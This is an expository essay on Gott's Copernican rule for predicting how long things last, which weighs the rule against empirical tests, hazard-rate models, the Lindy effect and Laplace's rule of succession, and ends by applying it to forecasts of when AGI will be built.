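Someone who wants to forecast how long a process will last can deal with time scales before turning to the rule:

1. List the time scales that might matter. They include fixed limits such as timetables and terms of office, typical lifetimes of similar things, and the time it takes for people or tastes to change.
2. Ask which of them could end the process within the period of the forecast. Erosion would eventually bring down a concrete wall, for example, but it had little bearing on whether the Berlin Wall would last another 24 years.
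3. Replace the rule where one of them applies. If the end is fixed, subtract the present age from the total duration. If the risk is constant, use that rate and ignore the age. If there are records of similar things, find what share of those that reached this age went on to reach the later one.
4. Check the current condition of the process. Caves thinks that a play's accounts and recent attendance say more about its prospects than its age and the record of other plays do.
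5. Use Gott's rule only if the earlier steps yield nothing, and only if the moment of observation can pass for a random one.

The musical *Cats* had been running in New York for 6,263 days when Caves checked in November 1999. A new show can close after bad reviews or when its backers lose patience, but *Cats* was long past those dangers. Caves thought the remaining threat was a change in taste and an almost complete turnover of personnel, over ten years to a generation. If we assume a constant risk of closing, with a mean remaining run of 20 years, the show had a 61% chance of running for another ten years, close to the 63% that the rule gives. The two estimates differ much more over longer periods. The rule gave *Cats* a 20% chance of running for another 68.6 years, while the constant risk gives about 3%.

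## How the rule has done when tested

Gott's forecast for the Berlin Wall came true, but one correct forecast at even odds is little evidence for the rule. He later tested the rule on larger samples, each made up of everything of one kind that was in progress on 27 May 1993, the day *Nature* published his article.

### Plays, leaders and people

Gott used *The New Yorker* to list the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows open that day, and phoned each theatre to ask how long its show had been running. By 2007, 40 had closed, and each had run for between 1/39 and 39 times its 1993 age after the forecast, as the rule predicted. Ord reports that 42 had closed by 2016, still with no failed forecasts. Two failures would have been normal in a sample of that size, but a perfect record is not very surprising either, since all 42 forecasts would succeed about 12% of the time if each independently had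 a 95% chance of success.

The next sample was the 313 heads of state and government then in power in independent countries. In 2007 Gott counted 295 successes and 17 failures, with one case still open, a success rate of 94.55% for the decided cases. To settle some cases early, he assumed that nobody would stay in office past age 100. At 95% confidence we would expect 15 or 16 failures in 312 cases, so the result is very close to the rate he predicted.

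Gott also calculated from population and mortality tables that the interval would be right for 96% of the people alive on a given day. The interval is wrong only during the first and last fortieth of each life, so it will be right for close to 95% of a group of all ages, however long its members live. The result therefore does not make the rule a good guide to any one person's lifespan.

### What these samples can test

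Caves's proof that coverage does not depend on durations also applies to plays and leaders. Gott's 44 shows would have given much the same result if every show in New York ran for exactly a year. Older shows would then always close sooner than younger ones. His tests therefore give almost no evidence about whether things that have already lasted a long time tend to have longer left.

Gott's forecasts could still have failed if 27 May 1993 had been a special day for the things in the sample. Forecasts made for couples at their own weddings, for example, would fail badly. Theatre has an annual cycle of openings and closings, so the date might have mattered for the shows. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* had been running for 24 days when Gott made his list, and it ran for another 765, almost 32 times as long. Had he made the list five days earlier, the show would have been 19 days old with 770 days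 to go, and the forecast would have failed. If many future hits had opened that month, his record would have been much worse.

The results therefore support Gott's assumption that he looked at plays and leaders at an ordinary time, which could have been false.

### Why the interval is easy to satisfy

Sober compares Gott's test to checking that a coin is fair by tossing it 100 times and seeing whether it lands heads between 1 and 99 times. Even a very unfair coin would pass. A better test would use the narrower predictions that follow from the same assumption. For something that is 50 years old, the rule gives a 20% chance of lasting between 33 and 75 more years, and a 1% chance of lasting between 49 and 51.

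The rule also gives definite probabilities for extremely long lifespans. The Soviet Union was about 50 years old in 1969, and the rule implies that one in forty repressive regimes that reach that age will last more than another 1,950 years. Sober is willing to bet that far fewer do. He thinks the best comparison for the Berlin Wall is other barriers that governments have built to separate people of the same culture. According to the rule, one in forty such barriers that reach the age of eight will last between 152 and 312 more years, and another one in forty will last even longer. Sober has no figures for either case, so he casts doubt on these forecasts without refuting them, but Gott's own tests leave them out.

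Some of Gott's successes look less impressive when we check the probabilities inside the interval. Queen Elizabeth II had reigned for 15,086 days in May 1993, so he predicted that she would reign for between 386 days and about 1,600 years more. Gott counted this as a success once she had passed the lower limit. She reigned until her death in 2022, but the rule had also given her an even chance of still being queen in the autumn of 2034, when she would have been 108.

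Gott also lists two successes from the United States Congress. In May 1993 the Democrats had controlled the House of Representatives for 14,024 days and the Senate for 2,336. They lost both 586 days later, within the rule's limits in each case. But under the rule they had only a 4% chance of losing the House that soon, compared with 20% for the Senate. The two forecasts count as equally good if the only test is whether the end fell within the limits.

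### A sharper test

One way to score a probability forecast is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event happens, a forecast of 90% gets a penalty of 0.01 and a forecast of 10% gets 0.81. A forecast of 50% gets 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

The question has to be chosen with some care. Asking whether each show will run for at least as long again would be pointless, because the rule always answers 50%. A fixed period is better, because the rule then gives older shows a higher chance than younger ones and can be right or wrong about the difference. The table applies this method to five shows for which Gott published dates, asking whether each would run for another year:

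| Show | Age on 27 May 1993 | Chance of another year under the rule | Further run | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Marisol* | 7 days | 2% | 10 days | 0.00 |
| *Kiss of the Spider Woman* | 24 days | 6% | 765 days | 0.88 |
| *Oleanna* | 226 days | 38% | 234 days | 0.15 |
| *Miss Saigon* | 777 days | 68% | 2,803 days | 0.10 |
| *Cats* | 3,885 days | 91% | 2,663 days | 0.01 |

The average penalty is 0.23, slightly better than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time. Gott picked these shows as notable examples, so we can learn little from the average about the other 39. Scoring all 44 the same way, with young and old shows separated, would test whether older shows tend to outlast younger ones, and whether the difference is as large as the rule implies.

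The rule did well on *Cats* in 1993 but could have misled someone who used it later. When Caves checked on the show in November 1999, the rule gave it a 63% chance of running for another ten years, but it closed 285 days later.

### Caves's bet on six dogs

Caves thought the best way to find out whether Gott believed his probabilities was to offer him a bet. A bet on human lifespans might outlast the bettors, so he chose dogs. In October and December 1999, he emailed the staff and graduate students of his physics department at the University of New Mexico to ask about their pets. From the replies, he listed 24 dogs with their names, birth dates, breeds and owners. He had the list notarised and put it in his personnel file.

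Six of the dogs were more than ten years old. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice the age it had reached on 3 December 1999. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long, but Caves offered odds of 2:1, so Gott would receive $2,000 for each dog that did and pay $1,000 for each that did not. Under the rule, Gott could expect to gain $3,000 overall and had a 7 in 64 chance, about 11%, of losing money.

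Gott refused, telling Physics World "I don't do bets" and that this one was biased against him. He said his formula applied to a dog picked at random from the 24, and that once all of them had died, the 95% interval would have been right for about 95% of them. Caves took the refusal as a sign that Gott did not believe his own predictions for the six dogs, and said Gott had therefore conceded Caves's main point.

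In May and June 2008, Caves contacted the owners and learned that all six dogs had died. None can have reached twice its age, since even the youngest would have had to live until December 2009. He would have won every bet and made $6,000. If each dog had had the even chance of doubling its age that the rule gives, and the deaths were independent, the probability of his winning all six bets would have been 1 in 64.

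Gott's forecast for the whole sample was also safe. When he checked in April 2000, less than five months after Caves's starting date, all 24 dogs were alive and had passed their lower limits. He reasoned that unless a dog broke the longevity record of 29.4 years, only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, could live to more than 39 times their original age. Without a new record, his interval would therefore be right for at least 22 of the 24 dogs, or 92%.

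The rule could succeed for at least 22 of 24 dogs on the first test and fail for all six dogs in the bet because the first test measured coverage, while the bet was about the probabilities that Gott's formula assigns to dogs of known age.

### Waiting for a title

The rule also predicts how long people will wait for something. Unlike a play, a wait doesn't need anyone to keep it going. It lasts until the event happens, as with the wait for an invention. In 1996, Gott made such a prediction for the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had not won the World Series since 1917. He gave a 95% chance that they would not win in the next two years but would win before 5077, if the team still existed. They won in 2005.

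Gott counts this as a success, and the win did fall within the predicted interval. But Caves points out that, under the rule, the team had only about a 10% chance of winning by 2005. If each of the 30 major-league teams had the same chance every year, the figure would have been 26%.

In June 2008, Caves looked at the city's other team, the Chicago Cubs, whose last title dated from 1908. The rule gave them an even chance of going another 99 years without one. If all 30 teams had equal chances each year, the probability was 3.5%. Caves argued that a reasonable assumption gave a very different answer from the rule, without claiming that equal chances were exactly right. The Cubs won in 2016. The rule had given them about an 8% chance of winning within those nine seasons, compared with 26% under equal chances.

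| | White Sox | Cubs |
|---|---|---|
| Last title before the forecast | 1917 | 1908 |
| Forecast made in | 1996 | 2008 |
| Next title | 2005 | 2016 |
| Chance of a title by then, Gott's rule | 10% | 8% |
| Chance of a title by then, equal chances | 26% | 26% |

Two teams are too few to settle the matter, and people ask about a team's wait because it has become famous for being long. Cleveland, the team that the Cubs beat in 2016, shows how much the choice of team matters. It last won in 1948 and had not won again by the end of 2025. In 1996, the rule would have given it a 62% chance of waiting that long, compared with 37% if all teams had equal chances. A fair test would score the forecasts made for every team in a given year.

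A baseball team that has not won a championship for 90 years may be a bad one, which would be a reason to expect a longer wait. But the players, managers and owners change well within that time, so the failures of the 1920s are weak evidence about the present team. Gott's rule counts all of those years as evidence about next season. Whether it should, for this or any other long wait, depends on how much the causes of the early failures still matter.

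Sometimes the causes even make the event more likely as time passes. In October 1999, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter asked Gott how long it would be until the Dow Jones average of American share prices next had a record one-day fall. The record, a fall of 554 points, was then 723 days old, so he gave a 95% chance that it would last between about 18 more days and 77 more years. In April 2000, 177 days later, the index fell by 617 points. Under the rule, the chance of a new record that soon was 20%. But share prices had risen since 1997, so a smaller percentage fall was now enough to set a record in points, which was a reason to expect a shorter wait.

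### How risk changes with age

To test whether age improves a forecast, we have to compare the hazard rates of younger and older things of the same kind. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, ran a related experiment on how people make predictions. They asked 350 students questions such as how long a pharaoh would reign in total if he had already ruled for 11 years. They also collected records of the real quantities and used them to calculate the best predictions.

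The records followed several patterns. Human lifespans cluster around an average, so it is sensible to predict that a man of 18, 39 or 51 will live to about 75, and the time he has left shrinks as he gets older. Film takings have no typical size, and the best prediction for a film's total was about 1.5 times its takings so far, whereas Gott's rule would predict twice its takings so far. For members of the House of Representatives, the best prediction of total time served was the time already served plus a constant. The students' typical answers closely matched all three patterns. Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that people do not follow Gott's recommendation to use a single prior of 1/T for everything.

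*Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?* (Mozer, Pashler and Homaei, 2008) suggests that the students did so well mainly because the results average over many people. That would weaken the claim about how each person thinks but would not change the records.

A more important problem for forecasting is that Griffiths and Tenenbaum multiply by 1/T without allowing for length bias, although their list of pharaohs covers all reigns. If we correct for this and keep their fitted curve, a pharaoh's average remaining reign falls from about 19 years at the start to 14 after nine years. Under their calculation, it would be about nine years however long he had already reigned. So for pharaohs, a longer past goes with a somewhat shorter future, which is the opposite of what Gott's rule predicts.

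### People and other animals

*Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (2026) compares death rates in 16 human populations. In all of them, the rate falls during early childhood, reaches its lowest point between the ages of 5 and 15, and later rises steeply. In Switzerland it is lowest at age eight. If people kept that rate forever, half of them would live for more than 10,000 years, whereas half would die within a year at the death rate of 110-year-olds.

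The rule's hazard rate can be far from the true one. Its rate of 1/8 per year is nearly 1,900 times too high for the Swiss eight-year-old, and at age 110 its rate of 1/110 per year is about 76 times too low. Yet Gott's interval has a success rate of 96% for the same kind of lives.

Ord notes that ecologists sort species by whether their death rate rises, stays constant or falls with age. The rate falls over much of life in many insects, rodents and frogs, which produce large numbers of young and do little to protect them. An older frog can therefore have more time left than a younger one, although frogs do eventually deteriorate with age.

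### Companies and governments

Studies disagree about whether a company's age affects its chance of surviving. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. It found that a company had roughly an even chance of lasting another ten years, whatever its age. Under Gott's rule, that chance would be 9% for a one-year-old company and 83% for a 50-year-old one.

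They first estimated the rate from companies that both appeared and disappeared during the study, which gave a half-life of only seven years. That was too short because it left out companies still trading at the end. Including those brought the hazard rate down to about 6% per year, which implies a half-life of 12 years. Anyone who tests Gott's rule has to avoid the same mistake, since leaving out unfinished cases makes things look less durable than they are.

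Other researchers find that age does matter. In *On the Mortality of Companies* (2022), Richmond and Roehner found from American and British data that the death rate falls until a company is 20 to 30 years old and then rises. *Zipf's law and maximum sustainable growth* (2010) cites several earlier studies in which the rate falls with age. It proposes that this happens because firms close when they shrink below a minimum size, and older firms have usually grown well above it.

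The studies may disagree partly because they count different things. Daepp and colleagues measure a company's lifespan from its first sales report in their database, and by then many companies have already survived their riskiest years as private firms. They also count a company as dead when its reports stop. Mergers and acquisitions made up 45% of these deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together made up 8%. Successful young companies may attract buyers. Daepp and colleagues also cite research showing that young newspapers in Ireland and Argentina close at a higher rate than older ones, which is some support for expecting *Nature* to outlast a new journal.

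A study of 2,256 political leaders, which Gott quotes, also supports using time already spent in power to forecast how long a leader will stay there. Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle found that it was the best predictor among all the variables they examined. But this doesn't show that leaders' remaining time in power follows the formula 1/(1 + Y).

The evidence on whole states comes from a model. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates agrarian states in which the elite grows until there are too few positions for its members, and the state then collapses. Unless they are conquered, the first states in the simulation last about 500 years and later ones about 200. A state approaching that limit has less time left than a young one. The time scale follows from the model's assumptions, although the 200 years agree with historical estimates. In the simulation,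 30% of states collapse this way and neighbours annex the rest.

### Species

Gott's forecast for humanity depends on whether older species are safer from extinction. Sober reports that the biologist Leigh Van Valen studied the fossil record in 1973 and found evidence that the age of a genus or family does not affect its chance of extinction. Under Gott's rule, a genus that is ten million years old should have a tenth of the extinction risk of one that is a million years old. On Van Valen's account, the two have the same risk if they belong to the same broader group.

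Van Valen explained this with the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Sober illustrates it with a species of bear that needs longer fur as the climate gets colder. The species becomes safer with age if its fur lengthens faster than the climate cools, and its risk of extinction rises if the climate changes faster. Van Valen's idea is that most species adapt at about the same rate as their environment changes, so how long they have already survived doesn't affect their risk.

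Sober acknowledges that Van Valen's evidence concerns genera and families, not individual species, and that Van Valen compares them only within the same broader group. The evidence therefore does not prove that a species' age is irrelevant. But it comes from actual extinctions, and it does not support the assumption that a species that has existed twice as long has half the risk of extinction.

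## When a longer past does predict a longer future

Suppose a café buys equal numbers of two kinds of glass that look the same. Each year the staff break half of the thin ones and a tenth of the tough ones. No glass becomes more or less likely to break as it ages, but its age still helps to predict how much longer it will last. A new glass has a 70% chance of surviving its first year, the average of 50% and 90%. After three years, only an eighth of the thin glasses remain, compared with 73% of the tough ones. A three-year-old glass is therefore probably tough, and its chance of surviving another year is 84%. After ten years, nearly all the survivors are tough, and the chance is 90%.

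Ord uses this kind of reasoning to explain the Lindy effect, the tendency of some kinds of things to have a longer expected future the longer they have already lasted. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after an anecdote about comedians and Lindy's Deli. The writer Nassim Taleb, who developed the idea in *Antifragile* (2012), thinks it applies to things that are not perishable and links it to things that grow stronger under stress. Ord argues that neither condition is necessary and that "the change is in the observer, not in the object being observed."

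The argument assumes that the glass in the café has a steady hazard rate and that the observer doesn't know what it is. It doesn't need the Copernican principle, whereas Gott presented his forecast for humanity as following from the single assumption that you are a random intelligent observer. A waiter who unpacked the glass and has watched it ever since can reason in the same way as a customer who picks it up at a random moment.

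Ord distinguishes two forms of the effect. If the café keeps records, they will show that old glasses break less often than new ones. This is an empirical Lindy effect, and records can confirm or refute it. If the café owns only one glass, of unknown kind, its survival changes only the owner's estimate. Ord calls this an epistemic Lindy effect. Experiments can't really refute it, so it is more useful to ask whether the owner started from reasonable assumptions.

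### Laplace's rule of succession

In the early 19th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace studied a similar problem, the chance that the Sun will fail to rise tomorrow given that it has risen on every one of the past n days. He compared it to drawing balls from an urn that contains an unknown mixture of black and white, replacing each ball after drawing it. He gave every possible fraction of black balls equal weight beforehand and revised the weights after each draw. If the first n balls are all white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). This is the rule of succession. The same calculation gives the chance that the next m balls are all white:

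(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

To apply this to the Berlin Wall in 1969, we can count each year it stood as a white ball and its fall as a black one. After eight white balls, the chance of another 24 is 9/33, or 27%, while Gott's rule gives 25%. In *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* (2009), Ronald Pisaturo calls Gott's formula mathematically equivalent to the rule of succession, but the two agree closely only when the time between draws is short compared with the object's age. For the Wall, the rule of succession gives 40% with one draw every eight years and 25.2% with monthly draws, and it approaches 25% as draws become more frequent.

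Ord does without separate draws. He gives equal weight to every constant hazard rate between zero and some maximum K, and averages the survival functions:

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

As Kt grows, the exponential term becomes negligible and S(t) approaches 1/(Kt). The chance of surviving to age t then halves each time t doubles, as it does under Gott's rule.

The maximum possible hazard rate matters when the process is young. If the Wall's hazard rate could have been anything up to 1 per year, its chance of lasting another 24 years was 25%. If the rate could not have been above 0.1 per year, the chance was 44%. Eight years of survival is less informative in the second case because the high rates it would have made less likely were already ruled out.

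### A formula for unknown rates

Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a constant rate with a gamma distribution, which gives each rate k a weight proportional to k^(a−1) × e^(−bk). A larger a gives less weight to very low rates. The number b works like b imaginary years of survival added before the process begins.

When the process survives for t years, Bayes's theorem multiplies each weight by e^(−kt), the chance of surviving that long at rate k. This replaces b with b + t and leaves a unchanged. Averaging the chance of surviving another s years over the new weights gives:

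P(at least s more years, at age t) = ((b + t)/(b + t + s))^a

Gott's rule has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives equal weight to every rate, however high. Laplace's rule also has a = 1, but b is the length of one draw. The hazard rate at age t is a/(b + t), so it falls with age for any choice of a and b.

The table applies three choices to a young process and an old one. In both columns, the future period is three times the present age.

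| Assumption | Chance of 24 more years at age 8 | Chance of 240 more years at age 80 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 (Gott's rule) | 25% | 25% |
| a = 1, b = 20 | 54% | 29% |
| a = 2, b = 0 | 6% | 6% |

Adding twenty imagined years more than doubles the chance at age 8 but makes little difference at age 80. The effect of *a* doesn't fade with age, so a mistake about how much weight low rates deserve persists.

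A positive b also corrects one of the rule's worst forecasts, the one for a couple one minute after their vows. With b = 20 years, their chance of reaching their first anniversary rises from about one in 525,600 to 20/21, or 95%. The wedding guest can make this forecast because it doesn't require observing the marriage at a random moment. Unlike Gott's rule, however, it requires a time scale, here 20 years.

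The weights should describe processes as they start. Weights based on impressions of things still standing need a correction for length bias, which multiplies each weight by k and so raises a by one. If every tenfold range of rates is equally common among standing walls, this correction leads to Gott's rule. (The same step turns the Jeffreys prior into 1/T².) If ranges of equal width are equally common among standing walls, the correction gives a = 2, and the forecast drops from 25% to 6%.

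### The median and the mean

Mandelbrot said that a person will, on average, go on to produce as much work as they already have. Taleb says that a book that has been in print for 40 years can be expected to stay in print for another 40. Others define the Lindy effect by the median, so that the book has an even chance of staying in print for another 40 years. Ord shows that the mean and median definitions are incompatible.

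If the median future duration always equals the present age, survival follows Gott's rule and the mean future duration is infinite. For the mean to always equal the present age instead, a must be 2 and b must be 0. A book in print for 40 years then has an average of 40 years left but a median of only about 17, and its chance of lasting another 40 is 1/4. Someone who applied this mean version to the Berlin Wall in 1969 would have given it the 6% chance in the table, a quarter of Gott's figure. Taleb avoids the conflict between the two versions in a footnote, where he makes only the broader claim that life expectancy rises with age.

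Taleb suggested in 2021 that a thing's robustness may instead drift up and down at random, and that the thing ends when its robustness falls below a threshold. Anything that has lasted a long time has probably drifted well above the threshold. Ord reports that the median future duration is then three times the present age, which would have given the Wall a 50% chance of another 24 years. The forecasts of 6%, 25% and 50% are all consistent with the idea that old things last, so that idea alone isn't enough to choose between them.

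### Where the effect stops

A longer past can predict a longer future even for things that wear out, because the evidence that an object is durable can outweigh the wear. Ord considers hazard rates that grow as a power of age but whose scale is unknown. Suppose the rate doubles whenever the age doubles, and every scale up to some maximum is equally likely. In the long run, the chance of lasting as long again settles at 1/4. This is lower than under Gott's rule, but once it settles it stays the same as the object ages, so the expected future still gets longer.

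The Lindy effect disappears if the hazard rate grows exponentially. If the rate doubles every ten years and its starting level is unknown, very old survivors have an even chance of lasting another ten years, however old they are. Ord suggests that this may explain why human lifespans don't show the effect, since adult death rates rise roughly exponentially. For people, life tables also leave little doubt about the level of risk, so one person's survival adds almost nothing to what we know about it.

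The effect also requires that failure rates close to zero be possible. If the rate cannot fall below some minimum ε, and the user otherwise follows Gott's rule, the chance of lasting another s years is Gott's probability multiplied by e^(−εs). With a minimum of 1% per year, an eight-year-old wall has a 20% chance of lasting another 24 years, not far below the 25% that Gott's rule gives. A 200-year-old wall has only a 0.06% chance of lasting another 600 years, although Gott's rule again gives 25%. The Lindy effect may therefore describe the first decades of something's life well but be useless for forecasting centuries ahead.

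### Predicting from past cases

Pisaturo wants to replace Gott's reasoning with a method that starts from earlier cases and doesn't require a prior for the hazard rate. Its main assumption comes from the statistician Bruce Hill, who proposed in 1968 that, given n past values, the next value is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 gaps they create, including those below the lowest and above the highest. This requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that we can learn nothing from their order.

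Suppose that four walls stood for 5, 12, 28 and 40 years. A fifth wall has a 1/5 chance of lasting less than 5 years, a 1/5 chance of lasting between 5 and 12, and so on. The two gaps above 28 give it at least a 2/5 chance of lasting more than 20 years. The gap from 12 to 28 lies partly above 20, and Hill's assumption doesn't determine where in the gap the value will fall, so the chance is at most 3/5. Coolen (2005), in *On Nonparametric Predictive Inference and Objective Bayesianism*, treats such limits as lower and upper probabilities. The data support a chance between 40% and 60%, and a more precise figure needs an extra assumption.

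Once the fifth wall is eight years old, the gap below 5 years is ruled out, and the chance that it lasts more than 20 years is between 50% and 100%. The range is wide because there are only four earlier cases. Coolen and his colleagues have also extended the method to include cases still in progress.

Coolen recommends the method for people who know very little beyond the data, or who choose not to use what they know. He quotes Hill's larger claim that his assumption may be "the fundamental solution to the problem of induction". Statisticians are still interested in Hill's assumption, and Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Posterior Inference via Hill's Prediction Model*, connect the recent interest with conformal prediction, a technique for putting ranges around forecasts.

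Gott's rule reappears when the only data are the process's own past. *Nonparametric Predictive Inference for Bernoulli quantities* (Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner, 2007) considers a system that needs ten working components. Engineers have tested two similar components, and both worked. The chance that all ten will work is between 1/6 and 1. In general, after n successes and no failures, the chance of m more successes is between n/(n + m) and 1. The lower limit is exactly Gott's formula for a future m/n times as long as the past. The upper limit is 1 because two successful tests provide no strong evidence that the components can fail.

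For the Berlin Wall in 1969, this method gives a chance of between 25% and 100% of standing for another 24 years. With these limits, a person with no other evidence would pay up to 25 marks for a ticket worth 100 if the Wall lasted, but would not sell one for less than 100. Using a range partly answers Norton's complaint that a single probability can't represent ignorance, although the method still counts past survival as evidence.

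Pisaturo concludes that Gott's formula underestimates longevity and gives only a lower limit for the chance of lasting. This is true only if future years are exchangeable with past ones, as the calculation assumes. That assumption fails for a 50-year-old, whose remaining years are more dangerous than the earlier ones. Even when it holds, a forecaster with a reason to expect high rates can go below the limit, as the choice a = 2 does by giving 6%. The limit shows how much support the data give on their own, not a guaranteed minimum.

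These limits are useful to engineers, who often have to assess equipment that has never failed. Coolen (2006), in *On probabilistic safety assessment in the case of zero failures*, found that the upper estimate of the failure rate depends on how far ahead the assessment extends, as well as on how long the equipment has worked. The formula n/(n + m) helps explain this. After eight years without failure, its lower limit on the chance of surviving the next year matches a constant failure rate of about 12% per year, but its lower limit for the next 24 years matches a rate of about 6%.

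### Total births and future births

Pisaturo also uses the difference between total and future duration to attack the doomsday argument. In *The Doomsday Argument and Self-Sampling Assumption are wrong* (2011), a summary of his work, he explains that the argument requires prior probabilities for the total number of humans who will ever live, formed without knowing how many have lived already. But Leslie takes his figures from threats to people alive now. He takes the probability of extinction within the next 150 years, or after about 20 billion more births, and uses it as the prior probability that the total will be 80 billion, since roughly 60 billion people have already been born.

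Suppose someone gives equal chances to a total of 80 billion human births and a total of 80 trillion. Learning that they are roughly the 60-billionth human raises the odds of the smaller total to 1,000 to 1, because that position is 1,000 times as likely in a population of 80 billion as in one of 80 trillion. But if they chose equal chances by weighing present threats, they were estimating how many people are still to be born. Sixty billion people have already been born whether or not humanity is about to end, so learning that number gives no reason to change the estimate.

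The charge is convincing against Leslie's numbers, because a person who does not know their birth rank could not turn "20 billion more births" into "80 billion in total". But the charge doesn't rule out a doomsday argument that starts from a real prior for total births, perhaps based on how long species usually last. Pisaturo makes an exception for Gott's 1994 derivation, because Gott applies the Jeffreys prior to total duration.

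### Choosing the unit by its risk

The rule gives very different forecasts for humanity depending on whether we count births or years. Pisaturo says to use the unit in which the risk is constant.

He illustrates this with a species whose only serious danger is an asteroid strike. If the yearly risk q is constant, the present is equally likely to be any year within a given period between two strikes. This is because the probability of having survived Y years so far and surviving the remaining N − Y years contains the factor (1 − q)^Y × (1 − q)^(N−Y), which equals (1 − q)^N and so doesn't depend on Y. Years are then the right unit. If the birth rate is rising exponentially, births are the wrong unit, because the risk per birth can't also be constant.

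Neither unit works if the species has just built a defence against asteroids. Suppose the yearly risk was 1% until now and will be 0.01% from now on. If the last strike and the next turn out to be 10,000 years apart, the present is probably in the first 100 of those years, because the old risk made a long past unlikely and the new risk makes a long future likely. Pisaturo thinks Leslie makes this kind of mistake by treating every birth rank as equally likely while expecting the risk to fall sharply once people begin to settle the galaxy.

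In the discussion under the summary, a reader objected that moving the present in this example also moves the date of the defence. Pisaturo replied that he keeps the present fixed and varies only how long ago the last strike occurred, which is consistent with how he set up the example. The reader also objected that a reference class concerns the probability of being a particular observer, which has nothing to do with the risk of extinction. Here the two were partly answering different questions. The reader's doubt matters for arguments about who you might have been, but estimating a hazard rate from survival does require measuring survival in a unit over which the risk is spread evenly.

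The standard often agrees with common sense. Monton and Kierland quote Gott's advice that travellers should avoid ships that have not completed enough successful voyages. Voyages are a better unit than years because a ship that spends a year in harbour runs few of the dangers of a crossing. But choosing voyages requires some knowledge of what sinks ships, so the user's knowledge of the causes limits how useful the standard is.

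### Gott's name and the user's part

Monton and Kierland named the "Gott-like shift" after Gott because, as far as they knew, he was the first to give a general argument that a greater age indicates a longer future. But the rule of succession already implied this for repeated trials in Laplace's time, and Mandelbrot described the Lindy effect eleven years before Gott's paper. Gott's distinctive contribution was to derive an exact formula from the timing of the observation alone, a step that the argument from unknown hazard rates leaves out. It therefore seems fair to keep his name for the formula 1/(1 + Y), but not for every forecast that favours older things.

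The argument is also closer to reasoning about causes, which Monton and Kierland distinguish from Gott's reasoning. When we reason about causes, we expect that whatever has kept a pyramid standing will probably keep doing so. A low hazard rate is a simple version of such a cause.

A user who gives up the Copernican principle has to choose a unit in which the risk is roughly steady, decide whether the risk rises with age, and supply a and b. Records are the best source for a and b. If all the recorded cases share one constant but unknown rate, each ending adds one to a, and each year that a case was observed in progress adds one to b. The table starts from Gott's values, a = 1 and b = 0, and adds records of institutions that last about 30 years on average.

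| Records available | Chance of 24 more years at age 8 | Chance of 24 more years at age 90 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Gott's rule) | 25% | 79% |
| 10 endings in 300 years of observation | 44% | 52% |
| 100 endings in 3,000 years of observation | 45% | 46% |

Ten endings remove most of the difference between the young institution and the old one, and a hundred remove nearly all of it. A user who studied only the institutions still running would miss this, because their survival adds to b while the endings that should add to a are left out. The table would also mislead if the institutions had different rates, as the café's glasses do. Older institutions would then keep an advantage no matter how many records there were, and the user would have to estimate how widely the rates vary.

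## Estimating how long AGI will remain unbuilt

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer program or group of programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Researchers have been trying to build it since the summer of 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of artificial intelligence. Gott's rule is tempting here because nobody has built AGI, so there are no records of how long it takes.

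If AGI is still unbuilt in December 2026, the effort to build it will be 70 years old. The rule then gives a 70/80 chance that AGI will remain unbuilt for another ten years, which leaves a 12.5% chance that someone builds it in that time. The median date is 2096, and the 95% range runs from the autumn of 2028 to the year 4756.

### Which year to start from

Today's AI systems come from a much younger line of research. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field switched to deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. If we count from 2012, the effort is 14 years old, and Gott's rule gives a 42% chance of AGI within ten years and a median date of 2040.

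Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy considers other dates in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). One is 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as the human brain may use. Another is 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols.

| Start of the effort | Age in December 2026 | Chance of AGI within ten years | Median date |
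|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | 376 | 2.6% | 2402 |
| 1956 | 70 | 12.5% | 2096 |
| 2000 | 26 | 28% | 2052 |
| 2012 | 14 | 42% | 2040 |

The same event would end all four processes, so anyone who accepts two of these rows will also accept a losing pair of bets, as with the Berlin Wall and the sectors. Choosing one row requires an opinion about how AGI will be built. Someone who starts counting in 2012 assumes that deep learning is the way to build it and that decades of failure with other methods are poor evidence about this one. Someone who starts counting in 2000 assumes that a lack of computing power was the main obstacle before then. The Copernican principle doesn't support either view, though either may be right.

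### Turchin's two forecasts

Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, applied the rule to AI in a 2015 post on the forum LessWrong, *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*. He argued that the task is too unusual for our priors to help. He dated AI research from 1950, which made it 65 years old, and got an even chance of success by 2080 and a 95% chance within the next 1,300 years. The second figure should be 1,235 years, because the 1,300-year limit applies to the total duration, including the 65 years that had already passed.

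Turchin then measured age by the amount of research done instead of in years. He quoted figures showing that the number of AI publications at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995, and grew by about 50% every five years between 1995 and 2010. Because of the recent boom in neural networks, he assumed that research was again doubling every five years. At that rate, the next five years would contain about as much research as all previous years combined. The rule gives an even chance of success before the total doubles, so the median date moved from 2080 to 2020. He estimated a 95% chance of success within 15 to 20 years, which meant before 2035.

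Reaching the 95% figure takes longer than he allowed. Under the rule, the chance reaches 95% when the total amount of research is 20 times its present size, which takes 4.3 doublings, or almost 22 years. The chance is 87.5% after 15 years and about 94% after 20.

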